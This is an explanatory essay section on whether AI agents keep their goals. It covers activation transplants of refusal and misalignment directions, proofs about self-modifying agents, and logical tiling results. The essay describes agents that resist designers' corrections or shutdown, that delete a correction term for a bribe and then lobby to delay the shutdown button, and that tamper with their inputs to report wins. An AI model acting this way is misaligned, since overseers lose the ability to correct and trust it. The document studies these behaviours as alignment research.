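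Researchers can also join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching. *Represented but misread* (2026) stitches together two checkpoints of the language model Apertus, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and measures how well each combination makes a judgement about textbook summaries. Guessing scores zero, and a tendency to get the judgement backwards scores below zero. The original model scored 0.43. A combination of its first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 scored 0.59. The reverse combination, with 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 original ones, scored −0.50, worse than the fine-tuned model itself. A transplant can therefore produce behaviour more extreme than that of either source model, and it would be a mistake to attribute such behaviour to the part that moved.

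### What a pass leaves open

A host that shows the donor's aim may have had it all along. Armstrong and colleagues could use a model as a host for refusal only if it already refused at least half of the harmful prompts and its own refusal direction worked, since otherwise there was nothing to recover. They excluded one model that refused only 9%. The hosts also didn't need a donor, because a direction built inside the host from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%. They conclude from this that the refusal mechanism corresponds across models, which seems right, but it doesn't show that a direction could bring refusal into a mind that lacked it.

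Syed's data include a case much closer to that. He added each misalignment direction to the same model as it was before training on insecure code. In three of the four models, the number of affected answers stayed at 4 out of 115, and in the fourth it rose from 4 to 14. The trained versions had between 49 and 83. The direction could suppress an existing disposition but could barely create one, even in a host almost identical to the donor. Drake and Eberstadt's transplant created some misaligned answers, but they describe the persona as existing before fine-tuning, so it may be that the host had already inherited it from the shared pretraining and the transplant only had to activate it. A more demanding test would move an aim that the host clearly lacks, or one that opposes what it was doing.

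The host may also supply the goal's meaning. If the seed-bank agent's file contains the goal "maximise viable seeds", each host will interpret it using its own concept of viability. Forty hosts with a sound concept will keep seeds alive, but a host that has adopted the dye test from the earlier example will fill its vault with coloured dead seeds. The forty passes show that forty agents share a concept, which isn't a property of the file. There is a similar dispute about model stitching, and *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions an argument that two networks can fit together because they sort their inputs into similar clusters, even if the clusters don't mean the same thing in both.

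Most of these experiments also score single answers to short prompts, while the dye test might come in the vault's tenth year. Even in a short test, the host can get the right answers for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering meant to repair a model's reasoning often just pushes all of its answers towards one label. This looks like a repair on a standard benchmark, but testing the model on rules it already applied correctly reveals the bias.

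Finally, a transfer can fail because the new host differs from the old one. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied directions for cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect. A direction that controlled an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a sibling with the same architecture that had been trained to imitate a reasoning model. An observer could not have predicted this from the first model alone.

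### What a failure leaves open

A failed transplant is also ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the connection. Suppose the seed-bank agent's U reads the number of viable seeds from the seventh entry in a list of predictions, but the host keeps the electricity price there. The host will then try to raise the electricity price, even though the goal is intact and a simple translation table would fix the problem.

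Networks have a messier version of the same difficulty. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) calls transferring a weight update between layers of different widths "fundamentally ill-posed", because the update acts on a space that generally differs from the other model's in geometry, number of dimensions and coordinates.

For linear maps, Armstrong and colleagues can say how much damage the connection does. They define a coverage score c between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the donor's direction lies along lines where the data used to fit the map actually vary. They then prove that if the two models' activations correspond linearly, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the direction the map is expected to deliver and the host's own satisfies

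sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The map fitted on ordinary questions has c = 0.88 for refusal, so in the most favourable case, κ = 1, the delivered direction can be off by up to 28 degrees. Adding harmful and harmless prompts raises c to 0.995 and brings this down to about 6 degrees. If the data never vary along the donor's direction, the map delivers nothing at all, which is close to what happened with the school mathematics problems. In the experiments, refusal transplants with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those with c below 0.8 recovered 4%.

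So the 2% recovery was a failure of the map, because the donors, hosts and direction were the same as in the runs that recovered 102%.

However, some failures of this kind still count against a goal's robustness when a mind changes itself. The good map depended on people who knew where the refusal direction operates and chose 32 prompts to match. A mind that reorganises its own activations has no such help, unless it does the translation itself or keeps the old format. If its goal stops working because the format has changed, the goal has still lost control. But transplants are harsher than growth in another respect, because a host receives the component all at once, while a mind that grows around its core has time to keep the two fitted to each other. A transplant test therefore gives neither a best case nor a worst case for what would happen inside one developing mind.

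### What a long run of passes is worth

Suppose none of these problems arises, and a component passes in 300 independent trials without a single failure. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

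The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. Syed used it to check his method of counting affected answers. He found no errors in 60 hand-labelled answers, which put the upper bound on the error rate at about 5%.

A failure rate of 1% would be excellent for many purposes. For a mind that keeps changing, it might be hopeless. If each change carries an independent 1% risk to the goal, the chance of surviving 1,000 changes is

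0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The goal would more likely than not be gone by the 69th change. The true rate may of course be far below 1%, or zero, but 300 clean trials cannot tell these cases apart. To support a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 changes by the same method, one would need about 58,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also relies on two assumptions that real experiments tend to break. One is that the trials are independent. Armstrong and colleagues tested up to 110 pairs, but the pairs came from only 11 models, and a quirk of one model affects every pair it belongs to. When they allowed for this, their margins of error became two to three times wider. If 11 independent hosts had all passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 24%. Three hundred hosts made by lightly retraining a single model could provide even less evidence.

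The other assumption is that future changes come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The bound covers only hosts drawn in the same way as the 300. A mind that learns and redesigns itself is likely to leave that distribution, because redesign is meant to produce something new. Lin and colleagues' table shows a small example of this, in which passes at checkpoints 2 and 3 did not predict the failure at checkpoint 4.

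Assuming that each change brings an independent risk could overstate or understate the total risk. A goal may survive the first hundred changes because of some feature that will also protect it from the rest. Or each change may alter the goal too slightly for any single test to detect, and the alterations may add up. We can't tell which is happening by counting passed tests. We would have to understand why the component survived, and that understanding would supply most of an argument covering the whole class of changes.

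### Which goal was it?

The first step of the test is to state the aim that the component produces in the donor. This is hard because behaviour fits many goals, as the planner theorem showed for the caretaker. Even two ordinary goals can produce the same behaviour in every situation the donor has faced. For example, an agent that has only ever stored wheat could be trying to keep seeds alive or to keep them cold. These goals would require different actions in a host whose vault is full of tropical seeds that die in the cold.

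Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed language models a series of an imaginary user's choices, in which a moral value was always paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that favours justice and writes informally. They then swapped the pairing and asked the model to predict whether the same user would choose an assistant that avoids harm and writes informally or one that favours justice and writes formally. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so guessing would give 0.50.

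Nine models averaged 0.30 over 104,725 trials, and all scored below chance. Showing them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the reasoning often focused on the surface features. Which value the user had favoured mattered more, and when it was tradition, the models followed it about half the time.

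These scores don't show that the models have shallow values, because the models were predicting somebody else's choices from examples in a prompt, not acting on any aims of their own. Following the surface feature may not be a mistake, either. If a user has chosen the formal assistant 40 times, "likes formal writing" is a reasonable guess, and the examples alone support it exactly as well as they support the moral reading. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with human participants, who could tell which option expressed which value, but those participants had been told what to look for, so the checks don't show how people would do at the models' task. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

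The design that Ashkinaze and colleagues call "confound-then-deconfound" also applies to transplants. A transplant test needs hosts in which the rival descriptions of the goal lead to different actions. Three hundred vaults of wheat would leave the wheat-storing agent's goal as uncertain as one vault does, because the rival descriptions lead to the same action each time.

### Where transplants are useful

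A single counterexample refutes a robustness claim if it falls within the class of changes the claim covers, and transplants are good at producing counterexamples. For example, the result at checkpoint 4 refutes the claim that a weight difference learned at checkpoint 1 improves mathematics at every later checkpoint. This requires the claimant to have said beforehand which hosts and connections the class includes, because otherwise they can blame the adapter after every failure.

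Transplants also show where the connection between a component and its surroundings is weak. Armstrong and colleagues kept the donor, the host and the direction fixed, changed only the map, and found that a few prompts from the right region made most of the difference. A designer could test a proposed value core the same way to find which parts of its surroundings have to match before the goal takes effect. Those parts belong either in the core or among the theorem's assumptions.

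Transfer experiments can also test a proof's assumptions. The bound on the angle holds only if the activations of the two models correspond linearly, and no proof can establish that about actual networks. So the team fitted a nonlinear map, which predicted the host's activations only slightly better than the linear one. Separate linear maps for small neighbourhoods of the data did no better than a single map for all of it. A theorem about value cores might assume that every planner the agent could adopt would consult the agent's utility function. A single host whose planner ignores that function would show that the assumption is false, and such a host would probably turn up long before 300 trials had been run.

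## Would an agent that can rewrite itself keep its own goals?

In a transplant test, a researcher decides which goal goes into which mind. An agent that can rewrite its own program makes that decision itself, and according to a well-known argument, it would keep the goal it has.

Suppose the seed-bank agent considers replacing its utility function U with one that counts full shelves. It judges this plan with U, as it judges every plan, by the number of viable seeds it expects. A successor that cared only about full shelves would let the seeds on them die, so the plan scores badly and the agent rejects it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made this argument about advanced AI systems of any design. He called goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He expected almost all such systems to protect their utility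 functions from modification, but allowed that some exceptional ones would want to modify theirs.

This only requires the agent to foresee how the successor would behave and compare the results using its current goal, not to be attached to that goal. An agent that lacks either ability behaves quite differently.

### Three ways to value a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument. At each step, their agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ < 1 makes later steps count for less. The agent can make any modification at any time. A real system would be more limited, so a guarantee of good behaviour that holds for this agent is more convincing.

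They compare three kinds of agent, which add up the future differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on following its present policy whatever modifications it makes.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will follow whatever policy it has installed.

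Suppose each step is a year, and the seed-bank agent's present goal scores each year by the share of the collection that is still viable. If the agent keeps this goal, it scores 0.6 a year. If it switches to counting full shelves, it scores 1.0 a year by the new goal but only 0.1 by the old one. With γ = 0.9, a steady score of s a year adds up to s + 0.9s + 0.81s + … = s / (1 − 0.9) = 10s.

| Agent | Value it gives to keeping the goal | Value it gives to changing the goal | What it does |
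|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | changes |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | keeps |

The hedonistic agent could get the same 10 without filling any shelves, from a utility function that gives every situation a 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that installing such a function is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. They illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. After the reset, all it has left to do is stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving and could be hard to shut down.

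The ignorant agent sees a tie, so it may switch goals by accident. It would then score 1 by its old goal, although it expected 6. Designers can easily build an agent like this if they assume its actions affect only the outside world and never the agent itself.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem concerns the realistic agent. Let π₁ be its first policy, and suppose π₁ is optimal by the realistic way of adding up the future. Let π_t be whatever policy the agent has installed by step t. Then for every history h that the agent actually reaches,

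Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ gives the expected discounted utility of an action, measured by the original utility function. However often the agent has rewritten itself, it does as well by its first goal as it would have done with its first policy.

The proof is by induction. Suppose π_t still acts optimally and is about to install a successor that would act badly after some possible observation. The agent's beliefs give every observation at least a small probability, so installing this successor has lower expected utility than installing π₁. This contradicts the assumption that π_t acts optimally.

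Everitt and colleagues admit that part of this result is "nearly tautological", since they define the realistic agent as one that maximises its original utility while accounting for its own modifications. The more substantial part is that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That is much weaker, because the ignorant agent also has such a policy but may follow a different optimal one.

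The theorem guarantees that the goal keeps controlling the agent's actions, but not that its stored form stays the same. The agent may overwrite U with any function that leads to equally good actions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows this in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button that ends petrol production. It is indifferent to changing the pre-button reward for electric cars to 0.5 or 1.5, since it will build petrol cars before the button is pressed anyway. It refuses to change the reward to 2 or more.

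Such rewrites are harmless only if the agent has predicted correctly. Suppose the simulated agent had ruled out a fault that cuts petrol output from 10 cars per step to 7, and the fault later happens. The original function still scores petrol higher, by 14 to 10, but the function that gives 1.5 for an electric car scores electric higher, by 15 to 14. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent never rules anything out.

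It also depends on four further assumptions:

- The first policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows what each modification will do to its later choices.
- Its beliefs and utility functions are "modification-independent", so what it observes, and how it scores that, depends on what it does in the world and never on which program it is running.
- Nobody else changes the agent.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't cover the information that the utility function receives. The realistic chess agent will not reset its utility function, but it might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report wins.

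A realistic agent can also be inconvenient for its designers. If they got the utility function wrong, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If it explores because its designers told it to, and exploring lowers its expected utility, it may rewrite itself to stop. And if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will want to freeze the function as it is now. There is a way round this last problem. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a proposal in which the agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule P(u | h) for how probable each one is after history h. He points out that the weighted sum

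u′(h) = Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h)

is itself a single utility function that never changes. The agent can then learn about values and still have a fixed goal to protect, but what it protects is the learning rule. If the rule is bad, the agent will protect that too.

### An agent with nothing to improve

Hibbard also restates his own result, as a proposition that an agent will not choose to modify itself at all. It has three conditions:

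- The environment can reach the agent only through the agent's observations and actions.
- The agent has enough computing power to work out the value of every option exactly.
- It changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

An agent like this already finds the best action in every situation, so no new program can do better than the one it has. It therefore never chooses to change any part of itself, including its utility function and discount factor. This makes the proposition much less useful for a value core, because it doesn't show that a goal survives when the rest of the agent changes. The agent still learns about the world, but Hibbard treats learning as part of the agent's definition, not as a modification it chooses.

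A growing mind rewrites its planner because it can't compute the best plan, but Hibbard says the proposition cannot be applied to agents that only approximately maximise utility. He explains that it would be hard to extend because the proof has the agent value an option by working forward through everything it would later do. An agent considering an upgrade can't do this properly, since it would have to calculate with its present resources what it would calculate with greater ones. Hibbard's own design avoids this problem by learning from experience how its past actions, including any that increased its resources, affected its results. But the design violates all four of the assumptions he lists for the proof, so he recommends estimating and reducing the probability that an agent will depart from its designers' intentions, instead of trying to prove that it won't.

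### Small errors that grow

The theorem for realistic agents also needs exact optimality, and one might hope that a nearly optimal agent would nearly keep its goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this can fail badly. They take the same model and replace the perfect agent with an "ε-optimizer", whose choice may be worse than the best one by up to ε of expected discounted utility. If the agent meets this standard at the start, its expected loss from step t onwards, measured by its original goal, is at most

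min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most utility any agent could lose, and the first grows exponentially until it reaches that maximum. The first term grows because of discounting, which makes a loss of δ at step t count for only γ^(t−1)δ today. An agent that tolerates an error of ε today will therefore tolerate a loss of ε / γ^(t−1) at step t.

Suppose γ is 0.9 again, so the agent can achieve at most 10, and ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that. The seed-bank agent considers a plan to guard the seeds perfectly for 66 years and then install a program that does nothing. Judged from today, the plan loses 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096. This is less than ε, so an ε-optimizer may adopt the plan, which leaves the vault unguarded from year 67. For less drastic plans, the bound allows a loss of about 0.1 in year 23 and 1.0 in year 45. A higher γ slows this process. At 0.99, the same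 ε allows a total loss only after a little over 900 steps.

By contrast, the loss from mistaken knowledge doesn't grow over time. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), which is 0.2 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If instead its probabilities for its next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. The loss from a wrong discount factor doesn't grow either. In each case, the agent judges its successors by its slightly mistaken standard and never picks one that is worse by that standard, so the mistake doesn't grow.

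These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would decay. Their model also leaves out people who might notice the problem and correct it. If the designers cared so little about year 67, the agent would be doing what they wanted. The decay matters if they care about the distant future and used discounting only to make planning manageable, which seems more likely.

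Tětek and colleagues compare self-modifying agents with agents that cannot modify themselves, which they assume make a new choice within ε of the best at every step. But a fixed program could contain an instruction to stop work in year 67, and it would still be within ε of the best when judged at the start. So the decay occurs because one early choice can bind all the later ones, and self-modification is a very direct way to do this.

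The favorable result about mistaken knowledge also covers only mistakes about the outside world and about what to value. It assumes the agent still knows exactly how each possible successor would behave. Misjudging a successor would count in the model as a suboptimal choice, which is the kind of error that can grow. Everitt and colleagues named relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Doing so raises the problem of whether an agent can prove anything useful about a successor more capable than itself, which has its own literature.

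### When others respond to the agent's program

An agent can also give up part of its goal without making any error. This can happen when modification-independence fails because someone else treats the agent differently depending on which program it runs.

Holtman simulated such a case with a version of his factory agent that has a correction term in its reward function. The term makes the agent indifferent to when people press the button, so it has no reason to lobby for a delay. Just before the third step, a visitor that Holtman calls the Bribal Cat offers to create new petrol cars if the agent deletes the correction term. The agent turns down 4 cars but accepts 6. Its successor then lobbies to postpone the button press. In some runs the agent starts lobbying before the Cat makes its offer, while it still has the correction term, so that its successor will start from a position that suits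 the original reward function.

This agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense because it foresees what its successor will do and judges the results by its present reward function. As Omohundro argued, it has an incentive to keep that function, but enough cars would outweigh that incentive.

Holtman then added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function. The agent now refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006, as expected, since each petrol car is worth 2. A larger penalty would make the agent refuse larger offers, but an agent in a world like ours might then divert a great deal of its resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. An attacker could also demand two cars by threatening to alter the function, and the agent would hand them over even if the threat were not very credible. A penalty on all self-modification could also block useful changes,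 such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster, and Everitt and colleagues note that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones.

An agent's goals can change without anyone being hostile. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions an agent that changes its goals so that it will always choose to honour contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it. Judged by its old goal, the agent gains more from the deals than it loses by giving up the freedom to break them.

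### A goal can outlast its decision rule

In other cases the agent keeps its goal but replaces the machinery it uses to pursue it. The standard example is the causal decision theorist from the first section, which chooses acts by what they would cause. The following story is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.

Suppose the seed-bank agent decides by this rule, and a donor who is very good at reading programs will inspect its program tomorrow. The day after, the donor will set out a closed crate and an open tray of 10 rare seeds. The agent may take both or only the crate. The crate will contain 1,000 seeds if the donor has predicted that the agent will take only the crate, and will be empty otherwise.

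By the time the agent chooses, the contents of the crate are fixed, and taking the tray as well adds 10 seeds. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore takes both. The donor has foreseen this and left the crate empty, so the agent gets only 10 seeds. But if the agent rewrites its program today, before the donor inspects it, the rewrite will cause the donor to fill the crate. Under causal decision theory, the agent should therefore switch to a rule that leaves the tray alone. Its successor gets 1,000 seeds, and U counts seeds both before and after the switch.

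The replacement rule is strange because it makes the agent's successor treat donors differently depending on whether they inspected the program before or after the rewrite. If a second donor inspected the program yesterday, nothing the agent does today can affect that donor's crate, so the agent has no reason to install a rule that would leave that donor's tray alone.

A designer who put the original decision rule in the protected core to keep the goal in control would be protecting something the agent wants to remove. In this story, keeping the rule would mean 990 fewer seeds. Any proof about such an agent would have to specify which replacements for the rule still serve the goal.

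The agent might also change its goal instead of its rule. It could get the same full crate by adding to U a large penalty for touching open trays. Both plans are worth 1,000 seeds by its present goal, so its choice may depend on something trivial, such as which edit is shorter. If it edits U, the penalty may still be there when it meets an open tray that it would be better to empty.

### Changes that nobody chooses

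All of these results assume an agent that uses an explicit utility function to choose among its options. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to acquire such a function, because they would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them in that form. But a system that turns conflicting motives into a single utility function is making a very large change to its goals, perhaps the largest it will ever make. The theorem doesn't cover this change, because the system doesn't yet have a utility function with which to judge the outcome.

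An agent can also undergo a change without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that they consider only the agent changing its own utility function, and not someone else doing so. Holtman makes the limit vivid with a second creature, the Unstoppable Weasel, which gets into the agent's hardware and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. The agent may want very much to keep its reward function, but it has no action that would stop the Weasel. (Whether a value could be built to restore itself afterwards is a separate problem.)

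Goal preservation offers some protection against outside threats. Holtman notes that an agent has an incentive to block a process that would otherwise corrupt its reward function. But the agent can do this only if it foresees the threat, recognises what the threat would do and has some way to prevent it.

Gradual drift through learning may satisfy none of these conditions. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a learning algorithm that revises its behaviour from experience does not modify itself, because it follows one fixed policy that takes its whole history into account. So if learning slowly shifts an agent's goal, the agent never faces a choice between the old goal and the new one. In the Redwood Research scenario from the first section, the AI notices that its attitude to democracy has changed and can't tell why. By then it judges its options with the new attitude, so according to Omohundro's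 argument it has a reason to protect that attitude from being changed back.

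## Can an agent prove that its successors will keep its goals?

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows exactly how each possible successor would behave. An agent that builds something more capable than itself can't know this. If the seed-bank agent could work out every decision of a better planner in advance, it could make those decisions itself and wouldn't need the planner. It has to rely on a more general kind of argument, much as a chess player can expect a stronger program to win without predicting its next move.

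Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask in *Vingean Reflection* how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that writers cannot predict what characters smarter than themselves would do.

### An agent that acts only on proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) based such reasoning on mathematical proof. Their agents approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, like one tile repeated across a floor.

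Suppose the seed-bank agent has the goal G, "no viable batch is lost". It also has a formal theory T, which is a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and a description of the agent's world. The agent follows one rule:

take action b only if T proves "if I take b, then G"

Building a successor is one of the actions this rule covers. Let the successor have the same goal, theory and rule. The parent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it does know that every action will come with a proof that it serves G. This looks like just the sort of general argument the parent needs. Written out, it goes like this:

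1. The successor will take an action c only after finding a proof in T of "c leads to G".
2. So the parent can prove, in T, that if the successor takes c, then T proves "c leads to G".
3. If T proves "c leads to G", then c does lead to G.
4. So whatever the successor does will serve G.

The parent must prove the third step in T as well, for every action the successor might take, even though anyone who reasons in T presumably thinks that its theorems are true.

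### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for "T proves φ". This is itself a statement about numbers, because one can code proofs as numbers, so T can be used to reason about its own proofs. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

where "T ⊢" means that T proves what follows. In words, if T proves that φ is true provided T proves it, then T already proves φ. This holds for every theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list.

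The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

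For the parent, φ is "c leads to G". The parent can prove the third step for an action only if it can already prove that the action leads to G. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, means the parent would have to check each of the successor's possible actions individually, which is what it built the successor to avoid.

A toy model in the forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates the difficulty. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. It wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on.

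The obvious program, X, says yes to chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves that the successor wins. X wins if arithmetic proves only truths, but it rejects an exact copy of itself. To accept the copy, X would need a proof in arithmetic that X wins. That proof would have to show that X never accepts a program N that plainly refuses chocolate, which means showing that arithmetic never proves "N wins". Since arithmetic disproves "N wins", showing that it never also proves it would show that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't do.

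### A stronger theory for the parent

One repair is to give the parent more axioms than the successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₁ can complete the third step for a successor that reasons in T. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because T₁ includes no such assumption about itself.

But the successor reasons in T, so it can't approve a successor of its own that also reasons in T. To allow for one more generation, the first agent must reason in T₂, which adds the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₁₀ can have ten generations of descendants, each with a weaker theory than its parent, and the last can approve only what it has checked action by action.

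A designer could start the agent with far more of these levels, say a trillion, and it might never run out. This would be clumsy but might be good enough. Still, every rewrite that leaves the agent acting on proofs, however trivial the change, would use up a level, so an agent meant to improve itself would have to accept a weaker theory each time.

Making self-trust too easy is also dangerous. By Löb's theorem, a theory that assumes all of its own theorems are true is inconsistent, so it proves that every action serves G. Weaker forms of trust can also fail, as the procrastination paradox shows. Suppose somebody must test the vault's fire alarm once, at any time. If each generation may put off the test because its successor has proved that the test will happen, all of them can put it off and nobody ever tests the alarm.

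### Trust over an unspecified number of years

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a way to stop the theories from weakening, called parametric polymorphism. In a simple version, the agent's theory P contains a symbol κ for some whole number and the axiom that, for every statement φ,

if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

This is weaker than full self-trust, because a proof about κ guarantees only the same statement about κ − 1. It is also safe to assume, because P's theorems are true for every value of κ if its other axioms are true. When κ is 0, the axiom has no effect. If all of P's theorems are true when κ is 5, then the axiom is true when κ is 6, and the same reasoning works from each number to the next.

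Suppose the agent's goal is that no viable batch is lost this year or in the κ years after it. The parent checks this year directly. Its successor will act next year only on a proof in P that the batches will be safe in that year and the κ years after that. The axiom lets the parent rely on this proof for all but the last of those years, which are exactly the years it still needs to cover. If κ is 0, only this year counts, and the parent has already checked it. The successor uses the same P as the parent, so the argument can be repeated for any number of generations.

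According to a commenter on Squark's 2014 post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, no agent in the chain ever discovers anything about κ, so no later generation will discover that κ is too small and be unable to continue.

However, since P can't prove that κ is greater than 0, the agent can't use a successor's proof to show that something will happen eventually. This prevents the procrastination paradox, because the agent must test the alarm itself, but it also stops the agent from delegating the test to a reliable successor. The method therefore suits goals like "nothing goes wrong" better than goals like "something gets done". The agents are also satisficers, which accept any action that provably meets the goal. The same commenter places them first in a series of agents that can provably approve agents like themselves. Next are "meliorizers", which only improve on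 some fallback policy, so even they fall short of maximising utility.

Work on the logical version continues. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that the agent should prove that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety itself. The agent would then never need to infer "it is true" from "T proves it", although anyone who relied on the agent would still have to. Payor presents the idea tentatively and notes that somebody else had proposed it 13 years earlier.

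### From proof to probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) give some first results of this kind, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to make any of a stated set of possible modifications to the other. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones.

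Their agents use updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the story of the crate and the tray, the causal decision theorist rewrote its decision rule as soon as it could. A UDT agent has no reason to do this, because it would leave the tray alone anyway. It would also leave the tray alone for the donor who inspected its program yesterday.

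The simplest theorem concerns a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's results depend only on its behaviour and not on how its program produces that behaviour. Any policy that involves rewriting the agent is then worth the same as a policy that produces the same behaviour without a rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen everything its later self will do has no need to trust that later self.

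UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is above 2/3, even though pressing green twice would earn more. Such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem excludes such cases by assumption, which comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

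In the third theorem, the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not which action this will produce. Suppose it considers a rewrite that would force it to take a specific action in one particular later situation.

1. The rewrite is worth as much as pretending to make it and then taking the later action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of a present action and a later one.
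3. The agent expects its later choice, made by its usual rule, to do at least as well as the later half of that pair.
4. It knows it will follow this rule later, so it has no need to force anything.

So no rewrite is better than the best ordinary action. The agent relies on a later choice that it can't predict, which partly solves Fallenstein and Soares's problem.

The theorem covers only a very small class of changes, since each rewrite can alter just one later action and can't lead to further rewrites. The third step is also a strong assumption, because the agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, and must not underestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption almost defeats the purpose of allowing for unpredictable successors.

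They hope to replace this assumption with a realistic account of how agents reason with limited computing power. The best starting point they know is logical induction, a 2016 theory by Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and others. It describes how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and how to improve those probabilities so that no simple betting strategy can easily exploit them. It also lets an agent do some of the reasoning about its own beliefs that the third theorem needs.

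However, logical induction is hard to combine with UDT. A UDT agent acts as it would have committed to act at the beginning, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Martín Soto and Demski tried earlier to combine the two but did not get a tiling theorem, and the 2025 paper contains only conjectures about what would produce one.

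A follow-up manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to weaken the assumption in the third step. If the agent misjudges its later choice by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. The manuscript then argues that, under further conditions, learning shrinks the average error towards zero.

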